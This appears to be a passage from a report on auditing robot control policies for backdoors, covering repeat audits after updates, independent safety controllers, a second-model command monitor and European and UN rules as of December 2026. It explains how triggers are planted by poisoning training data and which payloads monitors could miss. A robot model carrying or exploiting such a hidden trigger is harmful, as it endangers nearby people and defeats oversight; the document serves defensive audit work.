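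The audit report should describe the search as well as its result, because "no backdoor found" is too broad. A more useful finding would be that the search covered added sounds of up to two seconds, detected all 20 test triggers of that kind, and found no such triggers in the delivered policy, but did not cover sounds combined with joint positions. The report should also identify the exact version of the weights with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes.

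### Repeating the audit after an update

An audit covers only the version that the auditor tested. In the scenario behind the European Space Agency's competition, an updated model was checked for security before it went into use. Kotowski and colleagues planted each trigger by fine-tuning, and needed to poison only a thirtieth of the original data to do so. Because a backdoored model behaves normally without its trigger, comparing a robot's performance before and after an update would not reveal a new backdoor.

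The second audit can take less work than the first because the auditor already has the list of inputs, the simulator and a set of normal rollouts, and can use the previous version as a reference. Candidate triggers that affect only the new version point to something the update introduced. A backdoor already in the old version will affect both and may look like normal behaviour, so the auditor still needs to search the new version from time to time without comparing it to the old one.

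Even a small update needs checking, including a change to the prompt, which doesn't alter the weights. A new adapter may contain a backdoor even if it is a tiny fraction of the size of the policy. If the company can't run a full audit each time, it can rerun the most productive searches after every update and test the combinations only after larger ones. It should also keep the last audited version ready to restore if the robot starts to behave strangely.

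### Protection that works without finding the trigger

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations combine safeguards, including careful choice of data, checks on a model's origin, filtering and continuous monitoring. They also recommend a dedicated testing team or a certification body for models in critical systems. Monitors such as *TMT* can raise an alarm when a trigger appears, but they also raise some false alarms.

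Provenance records show who supplied each dataset and model file, and whether anyone has changed them since. They could reveal that someone swapped the weights during delivery. They would not expose the contractor who recorded the warble, because the records would correctly name the contractor as the source. Provenance is more useful after an incident, when the company needs to know which recordings to remove and which other robots learned from them. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and pre-trained models it uses.

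An independent safety controller can prevent some payloads whatever the trigger is. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), part 1 of the ISO 10218 standard for industrial robots, covers emergency stops, monitored speed limits and a function that keeps a robot at a safe distance from people. Suppose a separate scanner measures the distance to the nearest person. Ignoring measurement errors, the controller has to begin stopping the robot at a distance of

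d = u(t + v/b) + vt + v²/2b

where v is the robot's speed, b its braking rate, t the controller's reaction time and u the person's walking speed. The first term is how far the person walks before the robot stops, and the other two are how far the robot travels. For a robot moving at 2 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s², with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a person walking at 1.6 m/s, d is about 5.6 m. At 0.5 m/s it is about 1.1 m. A controller that slows the robot near people can therefore let it work much closer to them.

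This protection works only if the policy cannot override the controller. The two should also not rely on the same sensors or vision model, or a single trigger might defeat both. Even with these safeguards, a distance limit cannot stop a robot from taking one crate in 50 to the wrong bay.

*SoK* (2026), a review of robot security, describes another independent check for robots that take orders from a language model. A second language model compares each command with the user's original instruction and flags any mismatch before the robot acts. This reduces the number of commands a backdoor can replace but adds a substantial delay. It would probably miss a payload that acts below the level of commands, such as one that makes a gripper open too early.

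### What the rules require in December 2026

European law on robots will change on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). The regulation's text requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" by third parties, and machines whose behaviour evolves must stay within their defined task and movement space. These provisions do not mention tests for poisoned models.

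The regulation also requires machines to record changes to their installed software, and manufacturers to keep a log of safety software versions for five years. These records would help an investigator find out when a suspicious update arrived. But if the supplier's model was already poisoned when the manufacturer installed it, the records would show only a normal installation.

An outside body must assess some machine-learning components. According to the European Parliament's summary of the regulation, these include safety components with self-evolving behaviour. A policy that only controls how a robot carries crates might well not need this assessment if a separate controller protects people.

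The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components (European Commission, *Article 15*). The article doesn't specify a test, so a supplier could argue that checks on its data are enough. A draft European standard, prEN 18282, is meant to set out suitable measures. Its description in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* covers both kinds of poisoning but repeats the law's "where appropriate".

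Even this duty does not yet apply to most robots. In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act so that its requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect Article 15, so they should include its provisions on poisoning. A robot could also count as high-risk because of how it is used, and the AI Act's rules for listed high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027.

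| Rules | Position in December 2026 | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Protection against corruption and foreseeable attacks |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Matching rules for machinery due by 2 August 2028 | Measures against poisoning "where appropriate"; no set test |
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Published February 2025; voluntary | Cybersecurity as far as it affects robot safety |
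| UN rules on automated driving | Adopted June 2026 | Safety case, several kinds of testing, and monitoring |
| UN Regulation 155 on vehicles | In use | A certified system for managing cyber risks |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 is the first to include cybersecurity requirements. The contents list of part 1 has one clause on cybersecurity in the robot's design and another on cybersecurity in its handbook, but none on machine-learning models. A contributor to the standard writes in ELE Times that manufacturers must now carry out a cybersecurity risk assessment. That assessment could cover backdoors. The standard applies only to industrial workplaces that exclude the public, so it doesn't cover a delivery robot on a pavement.

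Vehicle rules rely heavily on the manufacturer's own evidence. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to the summary of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and present a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe. A co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules depend more on this case and on monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer could include a trigger search in its safety case. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs covers how to show that a simulation is credible, which would matter for such a search.

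UN Regulation 155 covers vehicle cybersecurity more generally. The version in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) provides for a certificate for the manufacturer's security management and lists threats with countermeasures. Manufacturers must also show that they manage risks from their suppliers, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. This requirement could give a carmaker a reason to demand training records or access to the weights from the supplier of its driving model.

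Kotowski and colleagues note that the European Space Agency's catalogue of AI security risks includes data poisoning and trojans among the nine most common threats, but the catalogue doesn't oblige anyone to test for them. Software requirements for European missions come from contracts and from the standards of the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, which cover software engineering and quality assurance in general. An operator who wants a trigger search before every update can write one into the contract, along with the right to receive the weights, the previous version and the new training data.
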